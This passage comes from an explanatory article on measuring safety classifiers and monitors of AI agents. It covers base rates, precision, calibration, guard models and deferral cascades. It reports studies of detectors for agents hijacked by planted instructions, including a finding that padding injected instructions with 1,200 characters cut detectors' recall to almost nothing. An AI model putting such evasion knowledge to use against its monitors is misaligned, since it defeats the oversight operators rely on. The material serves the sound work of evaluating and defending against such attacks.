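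The correction assumes that the base rate changes but the distribution of cases within each class does not. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this *prior probability shift*, and other researchers call it label shift.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so some detectors look for signs of hijacking in the record of its tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or other anomalies in such records. In the test sets that included both normal runs and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did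 not test the detector on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. The table includes four of them:

- The *behavior* detector uses ten features of a run, such as its length and the length of the tools' outputs.
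- The *combined* detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The *sequence* detector is a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order and also uses the ten features.
- The *text* detector weighs the words in the full record.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user did not set. It needs no training on the benchmark. They ran it once with Llama 3.3 70B and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

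Each trained detector used a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck used its own rule, which flags a run if the model flags any action in it. The test set had 831 attacks and 825 harmless runs. The fifth column gives the precision calculated from these numbers for the test set, and the last column gives the precision if 2% of runs were attacks.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test set | Precision at 2% |
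|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 74% | 5.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama) | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 79% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck (Claude) | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 74% | 5.4% |

In the test set, four out of five of the combined detector's flags are correct. At a 2% attack rate, it raises about twelve false alarms for every correct flag, and an analyst has to read 203 of every 1,000 runs to find 15 of the 20 attacks. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.4%. Only the text detector remains precise, and its performance depended on how the benchmark runs were generated.

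Ranking the detectors by AUROC is also unreliable when attacks are rare. AlignmentCheck with Llama has a higher AUROC than the behavior detector, but Abbasi and colleagues found that its average precision over all levels of recall was lower at a 2% attack rate (0.089 versus 0.152).

### In defense of unrealistic test sets

A test set with a realistic base rate would be a wasteful way to measure these detectors. Including 831 attacks at a rate of 2% would take 41,550 runs. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues imitated rare attacks by discarding most of the attacks in the test set, which made the uncertainty range for the combined detector 2.46 times as wide as when they kept every attack and reweighted. It is better to measure recall and the false-positive rate on a balanced test set, then calculate precision for any base rate of interest.

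Reporting the two rates also lets readers apply their own base rate, whereas a single precision figure already assumes one, which can be a rough guess. *PreAct-Bench* tests how well monitors can predict, from the first steps of a run, whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. It pairs each unethical run with an ethical one, but reports precision at a base rate of 8%. That figure comes from studies of how many user queries are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

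At a base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B had a precision of 34.9% and missed 13.9% of the unethical runs. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 30.8%. No monitor met the paper's standard of at least 70% precision with at most 25% of unethical runs missed. That result depends on using 8% as the proxy base rate. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of 44% at a base rate of 8%, but 0.9% at 0.1%. For a monitor with no false positives in the test, however, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate.

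*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) makes a stronger case for measures that ignore the base rate. Its benchmark covers a different task, checking whether the references in scientific papers are real. In the set used for the main results, 54% of the references were fake. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real references, so its precision was about 71%. If only 2% of references were fake, its precision would be 4.0%, and that of the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be 16.3%.

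Kim and colleagues found that the order of the tools by precision does not change with the base rate. In the odds form of the precision formula, the base-rate odds are the same for every tool, so they cancel when two tools are compared, leaving only the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Readers can therefore still use a benchmark with far too many fakes to identify the tool with the highest precision.

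This argument is mathematically sound, but it applies only to precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the real references, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% and flagged 15.4%. Gemini therefore has the higher precision at every base rate. But choosing Claude over Gemini means about 12 extra false alarms for each extra fake caught at a base rate of 2%, and about 0.6 at 30%. An editor who considers a missed fake five times as bad as a false alarm would do better with Gemini at 2% and Claude at 30%.

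The 2% base rate in these calculations may also be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found fake references in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) at a 2025 machine-learning conference. They note that the share of individual references that are fake must be well below the share of papers affected. At a base rate of 0.5%, GPT-5.1's precision would be 1.0% and Claude Opus 4.7's would be 2.9%.

### The mix of harmless cases

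All these calculations assume that the false-positive rate measured on the benchmark applies in deployment. But harmless cases come in many kinds, and a classifier may flag some much more often than others. The harmless runs in AgentDrift include *hard negatives*, which are difficult to tell from attacks. The combined detector of Abbasi and colleagues flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives and 11.8% of the other harmless runs. If a share w of harmless runs are hard negatives, its false-positive rate is

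0.118(1 − w) + 0.387w

In the test set, w was 27%, which gives the 19.2% in the table. The base rate is 2% in every row below.

| Hard negatives among harmless runs | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27%, as in the test set | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| All | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold with the share of hard negatives, even though the detector and the attack rate stay the same. With no hard negatives, the attack rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to reduce precision as much. AUROC also depends on the mix of hard and easy negatives.

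Evaluators can partly solve this problem by publishing the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case. An operator can then weight those rates by the mix in real traffic before calculating precision. For example, if 5% of an operator's harmless runs were hard negatives, the combined detector's false-positive rate would be about 13% and its precision 10.7%. Abbasi and colleagues recommend this kind of breakdown. The method works only if the benchmark includes the kinds of harmless case that the operator will see.

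Machine-learning researchers had a similar dispute about ROC curves. Critics argued that the curves can't predict performance under a new base rate if the mix of subgroups within a class also changes. In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied that this concern applies mainly to one of two general types of problem, and that ROC analysis can be expected to hold in real problems of the other type.

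That defense applies only partly to hijacked agents. If the same attackers use the same methods more often, each attack may look the same as before, so recall could stay the same. But the harmless class is everything else that users ask agents to do, and that mix can vary from one company to the next.

The assumption sometimes fails for medical tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three found that recall or the false-positive rate varied with how common the disease was. When the false-positive rate varied, it tended to be higher where the disease was more common. If safety classifiers behave the same way, a benchmark full of attacks could make a classifier look worse than it would be in deployment.

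The ranking of tools can also change, as it does in Kim and colleagues' data. They ran the same tools on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The table gives each tool's precision at a 2% base rate, calculated from the recall and false-positive rates they report.

| Tool | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
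| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

(The figures for both Claude models come from a run in May 2026. In the September run used above, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about twice as many real references.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the older papers but much worse on the newer ones, because its false-positive rate rose from 5% to 25% while Sonnet's barely changed. The base rate is 2% in both columns, so it can't explain the reversal. The ranking of the tools holds at a new base rate, as Kim and colleagues found, but it may not hold on new papers.

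### New tools and a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues tested two larger changes. First, they hid the names of some or all of the tools in the test runs and changed nothing else, as if the agents had started using tools the detectors had never seen.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
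| Behavior | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed completely. The behavior detector doesn't use tool names, so hiding them had no effect on it. The combined detector had already lost its lead when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector's precision would drop from 23.8% to at most 2.7%, even if it caught every attack.

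The cause was that no training run contained an unknown tool, so the sequence detector never learned what its "unknown tool" input should mean. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one field of work at a time, along with all its tools, the detector's log-odds of attack for harmless runs rose by about 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by several hundred.

Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely fixed the problem. The false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, although the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.794 when no tools were familiar. But thresholds also failed in a detector without this flaw. That detector uses a ready-made text encoder to convert each step, including the tool's name, into numbers. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in a new field of work.

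Attackers can also change the scores deliberately. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to have shorter tool outputs, and the detectors had learned to rely on this difference. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the combined detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% and the sequence detector's fell from 68.2% to zero. They did not test whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

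The second change was to test on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs by commercial models. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 without an attack. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked these runs better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The combined detector flagged 22.5% of the runs with a successful attack and 22.4% of those without an attack. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 7.6% based on its AgentDrift results but 2% based on its AgentDojo results, the same as flagging runs at random.

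Detectors of the same types did much better when trained on AgentDojo itself, with AUROCs from 0.741 to 0.996, so the runs contain usable signals. Some signals come from how the benchmarks were made. Checking for five fixed phrases, which appear in nearly every hijacked AgentDojo run and in no harmless one, gives an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones.

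Abbasi and colleagues had not trained AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo or AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was at least 0.93 with both language models. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. On AgentDrift, its precision at the same attack rate was 5.4%. For a change in base rate alone to raise that precision to 32%, attacks would have to rise from 2% of runs to more than 14%.

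Neither figure can be relied on to predict results in deployment. The 32% is based on about 15 false alarms, and its 95% range runs from 20% to 59%. Meta had also tested the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may overstate the detector's performance. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

### Measuring how common harm is

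An operator also needs to know the deployment's base rate. To estimate it, someone has to label a sample that includes cases with low scores, because reviewing only the flagged cases leaves out the harm that the classifier missed.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. A uniform random sample would contain very few violations, so the system is more likely to select content that many people saw or that a risk model scores as suspicious. It then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias. For example, if an operator labels half of the high-scoring cases and one in 50 of the others, each harmful case counts as 2 in the first group and 50 in the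 second.

With the same number of labels, sampling by both views and predicted risk finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. The risk model is used only to choose which items to label, so a bad one makes the estimate less precise but not biased. In a simulation with a badly degraded risk model, the 95% range was 63% wider, but the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

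Labelling errors are harder to deal with. A language model labels Pinterest's sample, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Write r for the labeller's recall, q for its false-positive rate and π for the true base rate. The measured rate is then

measured rate = rπ + q(1 − π)

Suppose that 1,000 of a million views are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%, and that the labeller catches them all but wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless views as harmful. That adds 999 false positives to the 1,000 true positives. About half of the views labelled harmful are then harmless, so the measured rate is twice the true one, even though the labeller is right 99.9% of the time. Missed harmful views affect the measured rate much less. If the labeller caught only 90% of them, the measured rate would fall from 0.20% to 0.19%.

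The formula can be solved for the true base rate, which gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

π = (measured rate − q) / (r − q)

With a measured rate of 0.19%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the correction recovers the true base rate of 0.1%. But it subtracts the false-positive rate from a measured rate of similar size, so the result is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If experts check 10,000 harmless items and find that the labeller got 10 wrong, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected base rate would then be anywhere from 0.16% down to 0.01%.

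Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate. They correct it when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias grows large enough to look like a real trend. They also measure the labeller's errors on items from the same weighted sample, because popular or suspicious content may be harder to label. Most of the false positives are borderline cases rather than clearly innocent content, so part of the error comes from where the policy sets the boundary.

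Some methods need no labels for new cases. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimates the new class shares after deployment from a classifier's outputs. A simpler method applies the correction above to the classifier itself, using its benchmark recall, its benchmark false-positive rate and the share of traffic it flags. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* explains that this method works well under prior probability shift because the benchmark rates are still good estimates.

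When harm is rare, the estimate can be badly wrong even if that assumption is only slightly off. The example classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.87% at a threshold of 0.9. If that rate rose to 0.97% on new traffic with a true base rate of 0.1%, this method would estimate a base rate of 0.29%. The operator would conclude that harm had almost tripled, when the classifier had only started flagging a slightly larger share of harmless exchanges.

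Precision for a rare harm is therefore usually best reported as a range. If the base rate lies between 0.01% and 0.16%, the example classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.9 lies between 0.6% and 8.8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defenses against attackers who use synthetic media, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, with a false-positive rate that reflects the deployment's own harmless traffic. It also suggests reporting separate figures where base rates differ, for example by the type of action requested.

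The same paper suggests that operators limit checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. A defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 8% if 0.1% of interactions are attacks, and 48% if 1% are. An operator who checked only decisions with the 1% attack rate would get the higher precision from the same defense, but would miss attacks everywhere else.

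## Whether scores need to be usable as probabilities

Defenders of ranking measures can argue that calibration is a minor concern. A company that runs one classifier with one threshold needs only the order of the scores. A developer with labelled cases can also recalibrate the scores without changing their order, as long as higher scores mean more harm.

The opposing view is that operators do more with a score than compare it with one threshold. For instance, a manager can estimate the number of harmful exchanges by adding up the scores. In the example of 1,000 exchanges, the raw scores add up to 145 and the recalibrated scores to 80, the true number of harmful exchanges.

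An operator who combines two classifiers also needs more than the order of each one's scores. McKenzie and colleagues average the scores of a probe and a language model, which assumes that both use comparable scales. That assumption can fail if the language model is overconfident, for example if its scores of 0.60 and 0.99 should be 0.52 and 0.68.

| Exchange | Probe | Language model, raw | Average | Language model, corrected | Average |
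|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The correction doesn't change the language model's own ranking, but it reverses the combined ranking. The same problem arises when reviewers work through a single queue filled by several classifiers, because an overconfident classifier's cases go to the front. A weighted sum can correct for a difference in scale, but the developers need labelled data to choose the weights.

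### How overconfident guard models are

A guard model typically labels text by giving one logit to the word "safe" and another to "unsafe". Subtracting the first from the second gives the log-odds of harm. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. It measured expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing the model's confidence in its verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", with the share of verdicts that were right.

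WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The error varied widely between benchmarks. Llama-Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on the prompts of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

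Part of the problem may be that a single word can shift these models' scores substantially. Llama-Guard assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5% for a blank prompt, but only 18.2% for a prompt consisting of the word "unsafe", which requests nothing.

### Temperature scaling, step by step

The usual repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides every log-odds by one positive number, the temperature T. The developer proceeds as follows:

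1. Run the guard model on labelled cases that it was not trained on, and record the log-odds z of harm for each.
2. For a trial value of T, compute the new probability of harm, 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).
3. Calculate the average logarithmic score of these probabilities, and choose the T that makes it lowest.
4. Divide all future log-odds by that T.

Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by a constant, T. Suppose a guard model's log-odds are always 3 or −3, so it always gives its verdict a probability of about 95%, but only 75% of its verdicts are right. A probability of 75% corresponds to log-odds of about 1.1, so the best T is 3 / 1.1, or about 2.7. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

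Temperature scaling divides a classifier's log-odds, z, by a positive number T. This doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because a probability is above 0.5 when its log-odds are positive, and dividing by T doesn't change their sign. With two classes, the order of confidence also stays the same, because confidence depends only on how far z is from zero. (With three or more classes, confidence depends on several gaps between logits, and the order can change.) Verdicts at other thresholds can change. With T = 2.7, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.75, so an operator who blocks everything above 0.9 would no longer block that input.

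A single temperature can't correct every kind of error. The example classifier's scores of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9 are all too high. Lowering 0.05 and 0.4 requires a temperature T below 1, but lowering 0.9 requires T above 1.

*Contextual calibration*, which Liu and colleagues also tested, shifts the log-odds, whereas temperature scaling divides them. It needs no labels. The developer gives the guard model a blank input and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias to remove. Both methods preserve the order of the probabilities of harm, but contextual calibration can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 199, and any prompt with a raw score above 0.5% then counts as harmful. On HarmBench's prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, because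 all of those prompts are harmful. On OpenAI's moderation set, which includes harmless text, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

### Where the labels come from

Liu and colleagues had no separate validation data for most benchmarks, so they fitted each temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and used it for all the benchmarks. The table gives average ECE over seven sets of prompts, including XSTest.

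| Guard model | As released | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

On XSTest, temperature scaling cut Llama-Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4%. Averaged over all seven sets, its ECE fell by only 2.2 percentage points, which was still the largest improvement for any of the six models. Temperature scaling helped more on replies, though it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%.

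Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got much better results with labels from the same source as the test cases. Hu asked six general-purpose language models to flag about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks, then fitted a temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the rest. All six models were overconfident, with temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues tested different models, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of the labels. But the results fit the objection that recalibration is easy only with labelled cases like those in deployment, and a change in the base rate alone can undo the recalibration.

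### Calibration and the ranking of errors

A company that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers wants the classifier's mistakes to be among its least confident verdicts. Hu measured this separately from calibration by comparing the error rate on all items with the error rate on the half of the items where each model was most confident.

| Model | ECE | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
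|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five models but misses more than half of the harmful items. Even after people review the less confident half of its verdicts, about a quarter of the rest are wrong. Temperature scaling would not improve this error rate for any of the models, because it does not change how each model ranks its verdicts by confidence.

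Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence calculated from logits, but worse at ranking errors. With stated confidence, OLMo's ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.040, but its error rate, averaged over all possible shares of verdicts kept, rose from 24.6% to 30.5%. A company choosing between these two scores for a review queue would do better with the logit-based score, despite its worse calibration.

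The same comparison covered four dedicated guard models on six of the benchmarks, and again good calibration did not guarantee good recall. The guard models had ECEs of 0.076 to 0.178, compared with an average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models, and they raised fewer false alarms. But ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, while the general-purpose models missed 18.2% on average.

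*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses companies that can't label real traffic because they promise customers that nobody will read their inputs. It trains separate models on public data to estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is right. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, it leaves one of 13 datasets out of training at a time and tests on it. The lowest average ECE was 0.206, for a model based on Phi-4 that judged GPT-OSS-Safeguard. That model's AUROC for telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones was 0.781.

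Using the best of these rankings for each of three guard models, a company could automatically accept 24% to 36% of verdicts with at most 10% of those wrong. Averaging the probabilities would give an estimate of a guard model's accuracy on unseen traffic, but not a reliable one. With an ECE of 0.206, it could be off by about 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the method to rank verdicts, with thresholds checked on real outcomes, but not to estimate accuracy.

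### What a low ECE can hide

ECE depends on how the analyst sorts cases into bins. Suppose half of a set of exchanges score 0.68 and 78% of those are harmful, while the other half score 0.72 and 62% of those are harmful. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into different bins, each with a gap of 0.10 between the average score and the harm rate, so ECE is 0.10. With five bins of equal width, both groups fall into the same bin, where the average score and the harm rate are both 0.70, so the errors cancel and ECE is zero.

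Overconfidence in one verdict can also cancel underconfidence in the other. Liu and colleagues and Hu use a version of ECE that puts a 90% confident "safe" and a 90% confident "unsafe" in the same bin. If the bin holds equal numbers of each, and 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 82% of the "unsafe" ones are right, their combined accuracy is exactly 90%, matching their stated confidence. Bin boundaries made little difference to Hu's results, however, since switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of items changed no model's ECE by more than 0.003.

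Rare harm causes a more serious problem because ECE weights each bin by its share of cases. Suppose a guard model has scored 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

| Score | Exchanges | Harmful | Share harmful | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9,950 | 80 | 0.8% | 0.995 × 0.003 = 0.0030 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.005 × 0.50 = 0.0025 |

The guard model misses 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges, assigning each a 99.5% probability of being safe. When it assigns a 90% probability of harm, the exchange is harmful only 40% of the time. Its ECE is still 0.0055, which looks excellent.

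The inaccurate score of 0.9 is the only serious calibration failure. It has little effect on ECE because only 50 exchanges received that score, although those are the exchanges the operator acts on. The 80 misses are mainly a failure of refinement. A score of 0.005 is nearly accurate for a group in which 0.8% of exchanges are harmful, but it doesn't separate the harmful exchanges from the rest.

Hu reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, which makes confident misses visible. OLMo's ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, while Llama's were 0.030 and 0.730. But these figures don't measure calibration in the usual sense. A classifier that gives every exchange the base rate of 8% is perfectly calibrated, yet on harmful exchanges alone it is always wrong with 92% confidence. The separate figures describe p(f | x), so they give much the same information as the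 miss rate and the false-positive rate.

The logarithmic score also exposes confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures to compare guard models on public benchmarks. The table includes the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, and five others. Average precision summarizes ranking over all levels of recall. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Guard model | Average precision | ECE | Logarithmic score |
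|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.906 | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's logarithmic score is more than three times as high. A wrong verdict with 90% confidence adds 2.3 to the logarithmic total before averaging, and one with 99.9999% confidence adds 13.8, although the two errors affect ECE almost equally.

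Qwen3Guard ranks cases best but has the worst ECE in the table. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be under each label, "safe" or "unsafe", and uses the difference in log-probability as the log-odds of harm, whereas the other models predict the label itself. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the score depend on the whole text rather than on a suspicious phrase. However, they tested the other guard models as released, without recalibrating them. Temperature scaling might close some of the gap in ECE without changing how the models rank cases.

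### Deferring to a more expensive guard model

A *deferral cascade* runs a cheap classifier on every case and sends only some cases to an expensive one. Probabilities should be especially useful here, because the operator has to weigh the chance of a mistake against the price of a second opinion. Suppose the cheap classifier's verdict has probability e of being wrong, the expensive one is wrong in 5% of cases, a mistake costs 10 units and an expensive call costs 1. Deferring is worthwhile when

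10 × (e − 0.05) > 1

or when e is above 15%. The operator should therefore defer every verdict with less than 85% confidence.

If the first classifier in the cascade is overconfident and needs a temperature of 6, as some of Hu's models roughly do, a raw confidence of 85% means a 57% chance of being right. An operator who applied the rule to raw scores would keep verdicts with up to a 43% chance of being wrong. But the operator could get exactly the right deferrals from raw scores by setting the threshold at 99.997%. The operator could find that threshold through calibration or through labelled trials of the cascade.

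In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) argues for calibrating before choosing a threshold. The paper tested this on extracting details such as camera and lens from 75,000 photo searches, not on detecting harm. Kotte used isotonic regression to turn a small model's uncertainty into a probability of error, which reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. A cascade then sent searches to a large model when that probability was above a threshold. This cost 31% less than running the large model on every search, with a slightly lower F1 score (0.91 instead of 0.932). It also cost 5% less than a cascade that set a threshold on the uncalibrated uncertainty. But isotonic regression can't reorder cases, so some threshold on the uncalibrated measure would have chosen the same searches, and the 5% saving must come from a better choice of threshold.

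*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* applies the idea to safety, testing 18 guard models on ten benchmarks. Recalibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from between 6% and 28% to below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter model came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost. Because this comparison is with the larger model alone, it measures the benefit of the cascade, not of calibration.

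*UniGuard* (2026) isolates calibration better by comparing two versions of a small guard model, one trained with an extra penalty for miscalibrated confidence. The researchers tuned a confidence threshold for each version so that it would decide at least 80% of development cases and defer the rest. On three other benchmarks, the version with the penalty decided about three-quarters of cases, and the other only about two-fifths. The threshold carried over much better with calibrated scores, which matters to an operator who can't tune it again for each new use. But because the penalty applied during training, it could have changed the ranking of cases as well as the scale of the scores.

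Developers can also build cascades without probabilities. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one that defers every case whose raw logit falls within a band around the probe's threshold, with the band's width chosen on validation data. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe was imperfectly calibrated, instead defer the cases closest to the median score. That rule works on their test sets because half of the cases are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two kinds. If only 1% of cases were high-stakes, the median would fall among harmless cases, and the rule would send those to the expensive model.

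Even a perfectly calibrated cheap classifier doesn't provide all the information needed to decide which cases to defer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues point out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that deferring by confidence ignores the later model's errors. The rule above relies on the assumption that the expensive classifier is wrong on 5% of every kind of case. If it fails on the same cases as the cheap one, deferring them wastes money.

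Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore trained a second probe to predict how much the expensive model would help. Its target was the probability the expensive model assigned to the correct answer minus the probability the first probe assigned to it. In one case, the first probe correctly gave a routine wrist scan report a low score, while the expensive model assigned a probability close to 1 that it was high-stakes. The median rule deferred the report to the expensive model, but the new method did not.

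With a strong expensive model and deferrals limited to 35%, the new method raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and AUROC by 4.0 over the median rule. With an expensive model that was worse than the probe on average, the gains were 6.6 and 4.4 points. Part of the advantage in the main comparison could come from how the methods combine scores, since the median rule averages them and the new method replaces the probe's score. But Pona and colleagues found that the new method still chose better cases to defer at low and moderate limits when both methods combined scores in the same way.

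The "calibrate" in the paper's title refers to the deferral threshold, not to the probe's probabilities. In one experiment, the target was at least 80% accuracy, with at most a 10% chance of missing it. The procedure accepted a threshold only if a statistical test on labelled cases ruled out an error rate above 20%. It missed the target in 5.6% of 500 random splits of the data, compared with 43.6% for choosing a threshold that looked accurate enough without this test. The safer procedure deferred more cases (45% instead of 21%) and found no acceptable threshold in a third of the splits. Both procedures still needed labelled cases from the same datasets as the test cases, even though neither used the scores as probabilities.

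## Whether measured performance survives new models and new inputs

A threshold tuned on labelled cases stays right only while new cases resemble the old ones. The joint distribution depends on the same assumption because, as Brooks and Doswell note, it leaves out time. Changing the order of the cases wouldn't change the table of scores and outcomes, so the table can't show whether a classifier has got worse over time.

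At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier in the example of 1,000 exchanges caught 72 of 80 harmful ones. If 40 of the harmful exchanges came in each of two months, it might have caught 36 each month, or all 40 in the first and 32 in the second. Overall recall is 90% either way, but in the second case it fell from 100% to 80% between months, which an operator deciding whether to trust the classifier next month would want to know.

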